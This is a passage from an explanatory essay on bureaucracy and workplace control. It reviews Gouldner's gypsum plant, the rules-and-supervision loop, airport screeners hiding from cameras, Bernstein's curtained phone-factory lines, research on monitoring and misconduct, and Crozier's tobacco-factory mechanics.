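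The manager, "Old Doug", died in 1948. Senior management ordered his successor, Vincent Peele, to increase production, according to *Patterns of Bureaucracy*, the Talking About Organizations podcast's summary of the study. Peele formalized job descriptions and discipline, insisted on the chain of command, and made supervisors report on more of their work. He restricted moves between jobs and stopped injured men from using the sample room. Old Doug's lieutenants resisted, and the company replaced some of them.

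Gouldner thought the rules helped Peele personally. They gave him a justification for what he did, made him less dependent on head office, and let him check on subordinates he didn't trust. A manager who had spent years in Oscar Center could have asked people he knew how things were going, but Peele was a stranger there.

The workers became much less willing to obey and put less effort into the job. About two years after the research began, when another manager had replaced Peele, they went on a wildcat strike, one that a union has not authorized. By then they had many complaints. Managers had broken promises, a traveling engineer had treated the chief union steward aggressively, and new machines had brought pressure to work faster. Foremen had also started doing production work, which the men resented as a form of close supervision.

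Most of what the workers had lost was not in their contract. In *Wildcat Strike*, Gouldner distinguished a grievance, which alleges a breach of the contract, from a complaint about something the contract leaves out, such as a supervisor's tolerance of lateness. A worker could take a grievance through an official procedure. He could not use that procedure for the loss of leniency, but he could instead press for higher wages, hold back output or strike.

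The settlement added bureaucratic procedures, and Gouldner thought it left many of the underlying tensions in place. The case comes close to a full vicious circle, because managers tightened control, workers withdrew effort and then struck, and the two sides ended the strike with more formal control. But both sides negotiated the settlement, and in an American factory of the 1940s some of the added procedures could have protected workers from their supervisors.

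### Why the mine stayed lenient

Peele had much less success underground. The miners resisted his rule against absenteeism, and the mine continued with few rules while the surface plant acquired many. Miners and surface workers had the same employer and manager, so the company's wish for control cannot by itself explain how much control it achieved.

Gouldner emphasized the miners' outlook. They were a close-knit group who believed that a miner should not have to put up with close supervision, and the danger of the work made their resistance seem legitimate. He also considered a more technical explanation, that nobody can define a miner's duties exactly because nobody can predict how much rock he will find. He played this down because the men who laid track in the mine seldom faced that problem, yet their duties were just as loosely defined.

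Michael Burawoy (1982) doubted this explanation in *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology*. He pointed out that track layers also face uncertain conditions, and that soldiers in combat work under detailed rules and close supervision despite the danger. He noticed two passing remarks in Gouldner's book that suggest the company paid the miners by their group's output. If so, the miners had a financial reason, independent of any foreman, to organize their own work and keep it going. A rule about minimum performance would also have had less effect on them, because a crew that slowed down to the minimum would have cut its own pay.

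Burawoy also compared the gypsum mine with mines in England and South Africa. Researchers who studied English coal mining concluded that where conditions change quickly, managers must either let crews regulate themselves or use a degree of coercion that is neither practicable nor acceptable. South African mining companies did use military discipline and brutal coercion, which was possible because Black workers had so few rights. The gypsum miners' solidarity may have been real, but they may also have needed a legal and political setting that let them use it.

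The mine and the surface differed in danger, pay, tasks and outlook, so one plant cannot show which difference mattered most. The contrast still matters for the loop, because a demand for control has none of the effects Gouldner described if the people it applies to successfully resist it.

### From the rule to the minimum and back

March and Simon arranged Gouldner's argument as a diagram, as they had done with Merton's and Selznick's. It begins when managers want more control and introduce general, impersonal rules, which make a foreman's power less visible. A foreman who orders a man back from lunch is openly using his power over him, and in a country where people believe in equality, the man is likely to resent it. If a notice on the wall sets the end of lunch at half past twelve for everyone, the foreman can point to the notice instead. Because his power is less visible, the men find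 his position easier to accept and tension in the group falls, which gives managers good reason to keep using rules.

So far this is a balancing loop, in which tension leads to rules and rules reduce tension. But workers also learn from the rules the minimum they must do. Those who care about the company's goals may ignore that information, but those who don't can now reduce their effort without risk, which widens the gap between what the organization wants and what it gets. Supervisors see poor performance and respond by checking more often and giving more detailed directions. This makes their power visible again, so the tension that the rules had relieved returns, and with it the reason for more rules.

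In the diagram, impersonal rules and close supervision each create a need for the other, even though a good rule at first seems to save the foreman from standing over people. Rules lower effort, which leads to closer supervision. This raises tension, which leads to more rules.

The argument requires workers who are not very committed to the organization's goals, though the rules need not be the cause. Gouldner described the rules as preserving apathy, since a worker who satisfies them can be left alone even if he takes no interest in the work. A single rule can also reduce effort only so far. Once everyone is working at the minimum, output can fall further only if workers break the rule or managers write another that reveals another minimum. For example, managers might follow a rule on the number of forms with one on errors per form, and the clerks would then know how many errors they could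 safely make.

March and Simon were puzzled that supervisors responded to low effort by supervising more closely, when they could instead have asked what was wrong. They suggested that the response depends on how authoritarian supervisors are and how far they regard punishment as part of their role. *Wildcat Strike* has an explanation that relies less on personality. Management could have tried to raise morale by setting the speed of the machines jointly with the workers, but it regarded this as an intrusion on its rights. It preferred new machines, a new manager and new supervisors, all of which it could control alone.

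### What else the rules did

Gouldner found that rules do more than explain the job and make power less visible. They also let a manager check on people occasionally instead of watching them all day, because the manager knows in advance what to look for. They make punishment look fair, since the offender had a warning. And they give supervisors leeway, because a supervisor can choose not to enforce a rule.

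That last function lets foremen use a rule to bargain. A foreman who ignores a cigarette under a no-smoking sign does the smoker a favor and can ask for one in return when a rush order comes in. Without the rule, he would have no such favor to offer. A company could therefore have many rules that nobody seems to follow, and a reformer who abolished them as useless would reduce the foremen's bargaining power.

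Workers can bargain with rules too. At Oscar Center, the union contract let men bid for other jobs in the plant, and they could use this right to punish an aggressive supervisor. The New York Review of Books describes a more drastic method, "working to rule", in which workers obey the rules that managers and union leaders have agreed on. These rules usually fit the job so poorly that following them exactly slows production sharply. Workers here use minimum acceptable behavior as a deliberate tactic, and the slowdown shows how much the employer had relied on effort and judgment that no rule required.

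Crozier considered this use of rules by both sides the most valuable part of Gouldner's work. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, he regretted that Gouldner had not built the bargaining into his general theory.

Gouldner did not think all rules work this way. He divided them into three patterns according to who supports them and how people respond when someone breaks them.

| Pattern | Example at the plant | Who supports the rule | Response to a breach |
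|---|---|---|---|
| Mock bureaucracy | No smoking, a rule that came from the fire insurers | Neither managers nor workers | None, except when an inspector is due |
| Representative bureaucracy | Safety rules, including a report on every case of first aid | Both | Education |
| Punishment-centered bureaucracy | No absence without a good reason | One side, which imposes it on the other | Reprimands or dismissal by managers, sabotage or strikes by workers |

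The men largely accepted the safety rules, even though these were more numerous and complicated than the plant's other rules and involved the most paperwork. This is evidence against the view that people resist rules because there are too many of them. Workers even wanted safety obligations written into the union contract, where they would bind management. Managers went along because they thought a safe plant was more productive. The loop in March and Simon's diagram describes the punishment-centered pattern.

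It is less clear how far such agreement can extend. Crozier thought Gouldner had accepted too quickly, and on inadequate evidence, that rules based on expertise do not cause the usual problems. Burawoy objected that Gouldner had derived whole types of organization from a few isolated rules. Workers and managers can both want fewer injuries, but they are much less likely to agree on what counts as a fair day's work, which a rule about minimum performance has to settle.

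### Was the new manager the cause?

Gouldner also offered a theory of where the loop starts. A new manager lacks the friendships and informal understandings that his predecessor relied on, so he uses rules instead. Gouldner argued that changes of manager therefore tend to make organizations more bureaucratic.

Crozier found Gouldner's explanation unsatisfactory because it depends on an outside accident, a change of manager. Every modern organization has to replace its managers, he wrote, but organizations differ greatly in how badly they suffer from bureaucratic troubles. If Gouldner were right, bureaucracy would grow and shrink with each succession, and the theory could not explain a lasting difference between one organization and another. Crozier also wanted to know why managers and workers held such different values and why friendly contact between them should decline.

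Burawoy found a further difficulty in Gouldner's book. The plant had changed managers six times in 24 years, and only the last change had threatened the indulgency pattern. Peele knew that head office would judge him by his results, but any new manager would have known that. Burawoy looked instead at what else had changed by 1948. The company was installing machinery worth $1.5 million, a project that had begun just before Old Doug died. Competition had increased since the war, and higher unemployment had weakened the workers' position. On this reading, Old Doug might have had to tighten the rules himself had he lived.

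Burawoy also suggested why leniency at a plant might lead head office to appoint a strict manager. The longer a plant manager depends on the workers' goodwill, the more he attends to their interests and the less to head office's. Head office then has a motive to use the next vacancy to regain control. If that happened at Oscar Center, Peele's arrival was a result of the plant's leniency rather than an outside accident, and part of Crozier's objection no longer holds. But the five earlier successions count against this explanation too, unless the pressure on profits had become much stronger by 1948.

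The loss of effort may also have a simpler explanation than that rules showed workers the minimum they could do. An employment contract typically obliges a worker to obey but does not state how hard he must work. Burawoy, following Marx, treated this as a conflict of interest, in which workers want more reward for their effort and managers want more effort for the same reward. One man at the plant predicted that if the company got tough, the workers would ask for higher wages, because "the pay is like a balance for the working conditions." Leniency was, in effect, part of his pay. When Peele took it away, a man could have worked less for the same reason he would have after a wage cut, without learning the minimum from any rule.

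If workers were using the rules to find the minimum, their output should have clustered just above the level the rules required. If they were instead responding to a cut in their rewards, effort should have fallen even in jobs with no stated minimum, and a raise should have restored some of it. Gouldner's case fits both explanations because new rules, faster machines, a weaker labor market and a new manager all came within a few years.

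### Experiments in both directions

An experiment can separate causes that occur together in a factory. Day and Hamblin (1964), in *Some Effects of Close and Punitive Styles of Supervision*, studied undergraduate women working in laboratory groups. They varied whether supervision was close or general and whether it was punitive. The women's feelings of aggression and their productivity both varied with the style of supervision. Because the experimenters chose the style, the groups' earlier performance cannot have caused it, which is an advantage over surveys of real workplaces.

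The experiment provides evidence about how supervision affects tension and effort, but it doesn't establish that people were aiming for a minimum. People may also work less because they are angry, or work badly because somebody keeps interrupting them. A laboratory group has no wages to bargain over and no earlier, more lenient supervision to miss. Supervision in these early experiments meant a person giving directions, not the electronic monitoring that many employees now work under.

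The vicious circle also requires that poor performance lead to closer supervision. Workplace surveys in the 1950s found that better-performing groups tended to have more supportive supervisors, and many researchers took this as evidence that good supervision improves performance. Farris and Lim (1968), in *Effects of Performance on Leadership, Cohesiveness, Influence, Satisfaction, and Subsequent Performance*, suspected that supervisors were also responding to the performance they saw.

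They had 200 male students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) play out a dispute in groups of four, with one as the foreman and three as workers who assembled fuel pumps and liked to rotate among three jobs. The foreman had to discuss a plan to keep each man at the job he did fastest. In 20 groups, the foreman's instructions described his team as one of the ten most productive of the company's 50, and in another 20 as one of the ten least productive. The other ten foremen received no ranking. The workers' instructions were the same in every group. After twenty minutes of discussion, the workers rated their foreman's behavior on seven-point scales.

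| Workers' rating of the foreman | Told his group performed well | Told his group performed poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive or critical | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Exerts unreasonable pressure | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Allows freedom in the work | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Maintains high standards | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Decides in detail what to do and how | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Tries to impose his own solution | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The differences in the first four rows were statistically significant, but the difference in detailed direction was not. Foremen who received no ranking gave more detailed direction than either of the other groups. Farris and Lim could not explain this and thought it might be chance. Believing that the team was doing badly made foremen harsher and less willing to allow freedom, but it did not clearly make them give more detailed orders, which is half of what close supervision means.

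A strength of the design is that the foremen's beliefs came from the experimenters, not from anything the workers had done. But the experiment lasted only twenty minutes and used students as foremen. The groups with supposedly poor records also did no worse at the task. Ten of the 20 reached a solution that combined the advantages of both ways of working, compared with seven of the 20 with supposedly good records. For the vicious circle to continue, a foreman's harshness would have to lead to poorer work, and in this experiment it did not.

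Farris had also followed real workers over time. Performance was more strongly related to several aspects of leadership when he measured performance first, which suggests that performance affected leadership more than leadership affected performance. A 1953 experiment by Jackson suggests that supervisors' styles are harder to change. When supervisors moved to new work groups, their new subordinates described them in much the same way as the old ones had. If a supervisor's style is mostly habit, subordinates' performance won't change it much, and this part of the loop will be weak.

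The most direct test of the amount of supervision is *Reciprocal influence of subordinate reactions on the rating behavior, amount of supervision* (1989), an experiment at Virginia Tech in which 126 undergraduates each supervised someone through two twenty-minute work sessions. The subordinate was working for the experimenter and followed a script, reacting to the supervisor positively, negatively or not at all, and then performing better, worse or the same. A negative reaction should have led to more supervision and a positive one to less, but the experiment found no significant effect on how much the students supervised.

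The experiment had about 14 supervisors in each of its nine combinations of reaction and performance, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The students also had little at stake, since a stranger's poor work for twenty minutes had no consequences for them. Peele had to report his production figures to a head office and could expect to be blamed if they were low.

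## How surveillance leads to evasion and more surveillance

Evasion means arranging not to be seen, and it can occur with or without minimum effort. A clerk who processes her required twenty forms a day and then stops is not evading, because she has nothing to hide from a supervisor who counts them. Her colleague may work harder than anyone else in the office but still evade supervision. She takes every difficult file to the copying room because her supervisor asks questions whenever a form stays on her desk for more than an hour. The workers at Gouldner's gypsum plant could learn from the rules how little they had to do, whereas someone who evades has to learn where the supervisor is looking.

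In *Inside Bureaucracy*, the American economist Anthony Downs (1967) stated the general claim as the "law of counter control": the harder a superior tries to control subordinate officials, the harder they try to evade or counteract that control. His earlier *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964) had set out his underlying assumption that officials pursue their own interests at least part of the time. These interests include security, convenience and the power to advance a policy they believe in, so even an official who is neither lazy nor dishonest can have reasons to keep things from a superior.

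In the 1964 paper, Downs also argued that people at the top of a tall hierarchy need extra channels that bypass the middle ranks, because officials distort the information they pass upward and the distortions tend to accumulate. Another of his laws is that any attempt to control one complex organization tends to generate another organization. His examples were the Bureau of the Budget and the General Accounting Office, which kept watch on other federal agencies. Downs expected agency heads to practice evasion too. They know that much of what goes on in their agencies does not serve official goals, so they go to great lengths to avoid a thorough outside investigation.

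The paper lists these as hypotheses, with almost no supporting argument. The law of counter control also covers only half of a loop, because it leaves open which side gains. If a supervisor adds ten cameras and the clerks find three blind spots, she still sees more than before and has no particular reason to add more cameras.

### Airport security screeners

The fullest account of a loop between surveillance and evasion comes from American airports. *A Self-Fulfilling Cycle of Coercive Surveillance* (Anteby and Chan, 2018) draws on interviews with 89 employees and their managers at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency whose officers screen passengers and their bags.

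The officers felt that managers watched them constantly but hardly noticed them as individuals. According to Boston University's summary of the findings, the more closely managers scrutinized the work, the less valued the officers felt, because managers recognized them only for their mistakes. One officer thought managers were "looking for excuses to slap you on the hand."

A camera could encourage evasion if a supervisor looks at the recordings only after a complaint. An officer who handles four hundred bags correctly and one badly will then hear only about the bad one. Good work can't improve his standing, so the best he can do is appear in the recordings less often. Jansen et al. (2025) discuss the same gap between monitoring and recognition in *Watched but Not Seen*. They treat recognition as a source of dignity at work, by which they mean a person's ability to establish self-worth and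 self-respect.

The officers responded with what Anteby and Chan called "invisibility practices". They hid from the cameras, took walks and lingered in restrooms. Managers noticed the absences, became suspicious and increased surveillance, which gave the officers more reason to keep out of sight.

A manager can see that an officer has gone but not why. The officer may want ten minutes away from a camera, or he may be avoiding work or hiding something in his pocket, and a manager who already thinks the staff are lazy will probably not look for a kinder explanation. Surveillance is also an obvious remedy for not knowing where people are, so the managers' response is easier to understand than that of March and Simon's supervisors, who responded to low effort with closer checking.

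Interviews support some of these links better than others. Officers are the best witnesses to how the cameras made them feel. They can also report what they did to avoid the cameras, though some may have exaggerated and others may have kept quiet. Managers can say that the absences made them suspicious. The step from suspicion to more surveillance is harder to establish from interviews, because managers may have had several reasons for their decisions. A manager who says that the airport needs cameras because staff disappear may have found that justification after deciding.

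Earlier research attributed the growth of surveillance to managers' wish for control and to cheap technology such as closed-circuit television and body-worn cameras. *A Self-Fulfilling Cycle of Coercive Surveillance* adds workers' behavior to these causes without ruling them out. To tell the causes apart, a researcher would need dated records from many airports, showing whether those where officers hid more later installed more cameras than others with the same budget and security problems. To show escalation, the records would have to cover several rounds of hiding and added cameras.

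### What the workers hid in a phone factory

Workers may also hide good work. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) is a study of a plant in southern China that was then the world's second largest mobile phone factory. Its managers had made the work easy to observe. Sight lines ran the length of floors as long as several football fields, hat colors showed each person's job and rank, and a whiteboard at each production line showed the hourly output.

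Bernstein was a foreigner whose presence among the workers would have changed their behavior, so he placed three Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary recruits. Only three senior managers at the plant knew who they were. The students lived in the dormitories, worked shifts of up to twelve hours and dictated their notes during breaks. In a month they completed about 800 hours of observation.

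The students' new colleagues quickly taught them two ways of doing each job: the official method, for use when a manager or customer was near, and a faster one. On one task, the posted procedure required operators to apply bar-code stickers one at a time, then take each finished circuit board out of its rack to scan it. When left alone, they scanned the stickers while they were still on the roll, and one student judged that applying them this way was at least four times as fast. Lines also used more people than the rules allowed. When an important visitor came, someone led the newest workers to a rest area until the visitor left.

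The workers had no financial reason to do any of this. The factory paid a flat rate per shift, and a line that beat its target gained little more than some idle time at the end. They did more than they had to and slowed down when somebody was watching, which is the opposite of what one would expect from minimum acceptable behavior.

The suggestion boxes on every line stayed empty. When the students asked why nobody told the managers about the better methods, operators said that explaining an improvement took more trouble than hiding it. Managers wanted data that an operator could not collect while doing the same task 2,400 times a shift. An operator caught departing from the posted procedure could also expect blame for whatever had gone wrong on the line.

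For the second stage, Bernstein had planned to make some lines even more visible. Then an operator told one of his student researchers that a line would be much more productive with curtains all round it, and he tested her idea instead. An average of 16 lines, each with a day and a night shift, were making nearly identical data cards. He chose two of these lines at random and had them curtained off for five months.

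| Defect-free units per hour | Before the curtains | After the curtains |
|---|---|---|
| Curtained lines, day shift | 220.1 | 233.1 |
| Other lines, day shift | 219.2 | 215.4 |
| Curtained lines, night shift | 211.7 | 246.9 |
| Other lines, night shift | 218.9 | 220.9 |

Bernstein put the improvement at as much as 10 to 15 percent. His statistical models give average gains of 14.5 to 25 units an hour, or roughly 7 to 12 percent. The most conservative model, which makes a single before-and-after comparison for each line, gives a gain of 21 units. But because only two lines had curtains, the margin of error puts the gain anywhere from about 2 to about 40 units. It is therefore fairly certain that the curtains raised output, but uncertain by how much.

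People sometimes work harder simply because they know someone is studying them. That explanation is less likely here because the night shift believed the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing, yet it gained more than the day shift did. However, crews swapped between days and nights every month or so, so each crew also spent time on days behind the curtain.

Workers attributed the improvement about equally to quick repairs, trying out new methods, and having fewer interruptions and no need to hide. On the first day, for example, the man who supported one line asked operators to copy down the English error messages they couldn't read. He had an engineering manager help translate them and posted the translations beside the computers, so operators could fix small faults themselves instead of waiting for an engineer.

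The curtain hid how people worked but not how much they produced. The factory's computers still counted every unit, analysts noticed the higher output after about a month, and many people then went inside to see what had changed. So the experiment is strong evidence that watching how people work can lower their output, but it does not show that an employer would gain if it stopped measuring results.

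### Why the factory had no spiral

The factory had surveillance and much evasion, but Bernstein does not describe managers tightening surveillance in response. They could hardly have done so, because they did not know what they were missing. Senior managers were surprised when they later heard what operators had said about their unused ideas.

Some of the hiding kept supervision down. One worker wrote 240 on the whiteboard every hour, whatever the computer showed, and the daily total came out right. He said managers came over to complain whenever the hourly figure missed the target. The false figures kept them away, so his evasion was part of a balancing loop.

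Bernstein concluded that only two arrangements at this factory were stable, and he called them equilibria. When sight lines were open, workers used signals and performances to hide their methods, and when there were curtains, they had little need to. He expected that if managers removed the curtains to see more, workers would go back to hiding their methods, leaving managers no better informed than before.

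The difference from the airport probably lies in what managers could see. A supervisor can notice that an officer is absent, but a phone worker who switches to the official method looks obedient. Managers respond to evasion with more surveillance when they can tell that something is missing but not what it is. By this reasoning, skilled evasion weakens the cycle, at least until someone discovers the deception.

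People assigned to watch workers may also help them hide violations. The factory's line leaders pretended not to see the forbidden shortcuts when their own superiors were present. Bernstein cites the sociologist Melville Dalton, who in 1959 described managers who were ordered to carry out surprise inspections but telephoned the departments beforehand with the time and route. Such an organization can double its inspections without learning much more, because its inspectors have to get along with the people they inspect.

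### Monitoring and misconduct

Hiding a faster way to apply stickers does an employer no harm, but employees also hide theft and fraud, which monitoring is often meant to prevent. Chase Thiel and colleagues reported in the 2022 article *Stripped of Agency* that monitoring can make misconduct worse. They first surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that monitored employees were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal equipment and work slowly on purpose.

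A survey can't show whether surveillance or misconduct came first, since an employer with a theft problem has good reason to install cameras. Thiel and colleagues therefore gave tasks to another 200 employees, told half of them that they would be under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. The monitored half cheated more. The researchers' explanation was that people who feel that someone else controls their conduct lose their sense of agency and feel less responsible for what they do. The effect was weaker among people who thought they were being treated fairly.

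In Downs's account, officials evade control because it threatens something they want, so they should behave well wherever they expect to be caught. If Thiel and colleagues are right, monitoring also weakens people's own reasons for behaving well, and they could behave worse even where no camera is watching.

A 2022 meta-analysis of 70 samples by Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar found small average effects, measured as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

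| Outcome | Average correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behavior, such as theft or deliberate slowness | 0.09 |

A correlation of 0.09 means that monitoring accounts for less than one percent of the variation in misbehavior. Another meta-analysis, by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, covered 94 samples and likewise found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance. It also found that monitoring was associated with higher stress. Workers' attitudes were better where employers monitored openly and less invasively. An average near zero can result from large effects in opposite directions, so these figures do not contradict Bernstein's curtain experiment, but they make it hard to believe that monitoring regularly sets off a spiral of misconduct.

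Surveillance reduces misconduct in some workplaces. In their 2015 article *Cleaning House*, Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that adopted software to flag suspicious transactions by waiting staff. They compared restaurants before and after adoption, using the different starting dates to separate the software's effect from general trends. Detected theft fell by about a fifth, and revenue rose by about 7 percent. Most of the change came from the same employees behaving differently, not from dismissals.

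Some waiters may have switched to kinds of theft the software could not detect, but if that had been the main response, revenue probably would not have risen. The restaurants seem to be an example of a balancing loop, in which theft leads to monitoring, which then reduces theft.

Being watched by colleagues can help too. Bernstein's later review, *Making Transparency Transparent*, cites several studies in which being observed by someone other than a superior motivated people to perform better. One of them, by Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti, found that supermarket cashiers worked faster when highly productive colleagues could see them. Cashiers usually can't dismiss each other, and they know how the job is done, whereas the operators in the phone factory thought their managers did not.

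### Scrutiny from outside

Surveillance no longer comes only from employers. *It's Always a Losing Game*, a 2024 study of how workers understand and resist surveillance, draws on research showing that companies combine their own data on workers with other sources, such as customers' ratings, to assess them in ever more detail. It also cites work by Shruti Sannon and colleagues on people who respond with surveillance of their own. For instance, a delivery driver who expects false complaints might install a dashboard camera, which adds to surveillance without any manager becoming suspicious.

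*Working in the Age of Ubiquitous Scrutiny* argues that monitoring from outside an organization legitimates monitoring inside it. An airport officer whom passengers film on their phones could have reason to welcome the employer's camera, because its recording might show what happened before the passenger started filming. If officers come to see their employer's cameras as protection, they have less reason to avoid them. Surveillance could then grow while evasion declined, whereas in the cycle Anteby and Chan described, both grow together.

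Outside scrutiny is therefore another reason not to infer a loop from a rising number of cameras. The experiments can't show whether there is a loop either, because Bernstein decided which lines had curtains, and Thiel and colleagues decided whom to tell about monitoring, so behavior couldn't change the surveillance. The restaurant study followed real decisions to monitor but measured only what happened afterward. Only the airport interviews trace the path from evasion back to more surveillance, and their evidence is people's own explanations of what they and their managers did.

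## How control over uncertainty becomes power

People gain power over others when they control something that the others need and cannot count on. An airport officer who slips away from the cameras gains some freedom, but not this kind of power. In *O Fenômeno Burocrático*, the Portuguese edition of his 1963 book, Crozier described how people gained such power in an organization he called the Industrial Monopoly, which had a rule for nearly everything. The Baripedia lecture notes *Sociological criticism of the bureaucratic model* identify it as SEITA, the French state's tobacco and match company.

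### Thirty factories and one thing nobody could predict

The Monopoly had thirty factories, about 10,000 manual workers and more than 2,000 other staff. It made a simple everyday product, which another state agency sold mainly to raise tax revenue. Production costs were small beside that revenue, so the managers faced little pressure to reduce them. Crozier thought this made the Monopoly a natural experiment, because with so little outside pressure he could study how the groups inside dealt with one another.

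His team studied three factories in and around Paris. After a month-long pilot elsewhere, they observed each factory, then interviewed a sample of production workers, half the maintenance workers, all the shop supervisors, and the managers. They later discussed the results with representatives of these groups. They also studied about two-thirds of the thirty factories in less detail, through visits and long interviews with managers and some union representatives. The Paris factories applied the rules more strictly than provincial ones, where directors and workers had more private arrangements. This makes the Paris factories useful for studying the effects of strict rules, though they are not typical.

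Head office set the same output norms for every factory after negotiating with the unions. Production workers could not lose their jobs, and seniority decided who did what. A vacant post went to the most senior volunteer of the same grade, even if the vacancy was temporary. If nobody volunteered, the newest person in the shop had to move. Supervisors kept the records and assigned people to machines each morning, but they had hardly any power to discipline anyone, and union delegates challenged every doubtful assignment.

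The machines still broke down, partly because the raw material varied. A long stoppage forced supervisors to reshuffle people under the seniority rule, so an operator could lose her usual place through no fault of her own. Only the maintenance workers, or mechanics, could get her machine running again. They were skilled men who had passed difficult trade tests, and most looked after three machines each. They answered to a technical engineer, so neither the operator nor her supervisor could give them orders.

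### What each group thought of the others

Production workers formally depended on their supervisors, but in the interviews they were friendly but rather indifferent towards them. More than two-thirds called their supervisor competent and only about one in five called him severe, yet nearly half would not accept that supervisors were important.

They felt more strongly about the mechanics, who had no official authority over them. "We depend on them, they are the ones who give the orders," one woman said. Three-quarters of the workers in the production shops said they got along with their own mechanic. But when the interviewers asked whether mechanics repaired breakdowns as fast as they could, only 33 percent said yes, while 55 percent said it depended on the man and 12 percent said no. More than half thought the mechanics' pay advantage was too large.

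At two factories, Crozier could compare the women who operated the machines with the workers who loaded them or collected the finished product. Only the operators dealt directly with the mechanics.

| Do mechanics repair breakdowns as fast as they can? | Machine operators | Loaders and collectors |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 45% | 25% |
| It depends, some make little effort | 50% | 50% |
| No | 5% | 25% |

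Crozier argued that the operators, though they depended most on the mechanics, held back from criticizing them because they had to work with these men every day. He pointed out that the operators complained more than the others about the maintenance service as a whole and about their workload, which were safer to criticize. The operators may also have seen more of the mechanics' work and judged it more fairly. The comparison covers only 58 people, so a few different answers would narrow the gap.

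The mechanics talked about the women in production much as a boss might. Three-quarters of the mechanics agreed that the women harmed themselves by not working steadily, as did 80 percent of supervisors. Nearly half of the mechanics said they often gave the women advice.

Supervisors and mechanics attacked each other openly. Of the mechanics, 46 percent doubted the supervisors' competence. A third of the supervisors doubted the mechanics' competence, and another 29 percent would not answer. When Crozier asked supervisors whether the mechanics weakened their authority over production workers, only 17 percent said yes, but more than a third refused to answer. He had interviewed only about ten supervisors in each factory, so the supervisors' percentages represent few people. Still, supervisors who had bad relations with the mechanics tended to be unhappy with their own position, while the mechanics'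 view of their position was not linked to their relations with the supervisors.

The mechanics also kept a united front. At the first factory, the researchers spent their early weeks mainly with production workers, and the mechanics felt slighted and boycotted the study. At the second, the researchers presented their plans to all the mechanics at a special meeting and got their full cooperation. The researchers later discussed the results with seven mechanics, most of whom had been less enthusiastic about their trade in their individual answers than their colleagues had. The seven let their most indignant members defend the official view, although they knew the researchers had seen those answers.

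Production workers had a reason to put up with this. The mechanics led the union branches in practice, and an open fight with them would have split the unions, which defended the seniority rules and protected the production workers' own privileges. Crozier found that production workers turned their frustration on management instead, and demanded that it keep the official system working.

### Keeping the knowledge scarce

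A breakdown gives a mechanic power only as long as nobody else can fix it. In Bernstein's phone factory, operators began to fix small faults themselves once someone posted translations of the error messages. A good manual could have had a similar effect in the tobacco factories. According to Baripedia, the mechanics' monopoly on expertise became absolute once all the maintenance instructions were gone. A summary on the French teaching site Cahier de Prépa adds that the mechanics kept their diagnoses and their work as secret as they could.

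Crozier thought that people tend to make the source of their power inaccessible to others, and even make it look irrational. The mechanics had something to gain from their colleagues' ignorance, whereas the workers in the phone factory hid a better method to avoid trouble with managers.

Managers had few reasons to end the arrangement. The Monopoly had no competitors, so it could afford the stoppages. In a competitive firm, an idle machine would have meant lost sales, and a director might have commissioned new manuals, trained the operators or brought in outside mechanics. The Monopoly's local directors also could not change the job rules. Crozier compared them to judges who apply a law they did not make.

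The mechanics differed from production workers in other ways that could explain their position. They were men, and two-thirds of the production workers were women. They also had scarce skills, higher pay and influence in the unions. Crozier doubted that sex mattered much, because the men who loaded the machines gave the same answers as the women who collected the product. But 75 percent of the women over 45 complained about their mechanics, compared with 55 percent of those under 40, and he found no such difference by age among the men. To isolate the effect of breakdowns, he would have needed a comparison factory with similar mechanics but reliable machines.

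The resentment also depended on how the Monopoly divided the work. Complaints were fewest where each mechanic dealt with twelve women who all had the same job. They were most common where he dealt with three operators while three other women at the same machines had no direct contact with him.

### Why more rules can mean more power

Crozier drew a general principle from the Monopoly: one person has power over another by controlling something uncertain that matters to the other. Something like this, which the rules cannot settle in advance, is called a zone of uncertainty.

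Suppose only one clerk in the tax office reads Portuguese, and no rule sets how long she may take to translate a death certificate. A colleague who must settle claims within fourteen days needs her goodwill. He would not need it if she always took exactly one day, because he could plan around that, or if he had no deadline, because he could wait. If the mail caused the delays, she would have nothing to bargain with.

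More rules can strengthen an office translator's position. Suppose a clerk can choose which files to handle first, so he can speed up one of hers in return for a quick translation. Head office then orders all clerks to take files strictly by date. The clerk has lost the only favor he could offer, but she can still decide how quickly to translate for him. In a thoroughly regulated office, the few people who still have discretion deal with colleagues who have nothing to offer in return.

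*The Bureaucratic System of Organization* presents it as a paradox that such power increases "in direct ratio to its rarity". Crozier had seen low-ranking employees in French public agencies whose opinion could settle important matters simply because they held one of the few strategic positions in an over-regulated system. He thought experts were especially powerful in such systems, as long as nobody could reduce their own work to rules.

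The proviso matters because another rule can also reduce the clerk's power. If head office hires a translation firm that guarantees a two-day turnaround, she loses her advantage. Crozier did not measure any ratio either. His cases support the more modest claim that when rules settle everything except the matter people care about most, whoever controls that matter gains power. In the Monopoly, production workers therefore wanted more bureaucracy, according to Baripedia, while the mechanics wanted to keep their own area vague.

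People without special expertise also control a source of uncertainty, because they decide how much to do beyond what the rules require. French public employees have repeatedly exploited this by working to rule, which they call the *grève du zèle*. Crozier took the resulting slowdowns as proof that rules cannot cover everything and that managers therefore have to bargain for their employees' support.

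Following the rules literally causes serious delays only when many staff do it. One tax clerk who reads every instruction twice delays only her own files, but ten can stop the refunds. Managers could respond by writing better rules, since a slowdown proves only that the current ones are incomplete. To prevent another slowdown, though, they would have to foresee every case, and the tax office had not foreseen a death certificate in a foreign language. Each new rule would also give staff another requirement to follow literally.

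### From mechanics to departments

Crozier inferred the mechanics' power largely from what people said about one another. Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), working in Britain and Canada, turned the idea into testable hypotheses about whole departments. *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* treated an organization as a system of interdependent departments and moved attention from a superior's personal power over a subordinate to the power that comes from how work is divided among departments.

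In their theory, a department's power depends on three conditions:

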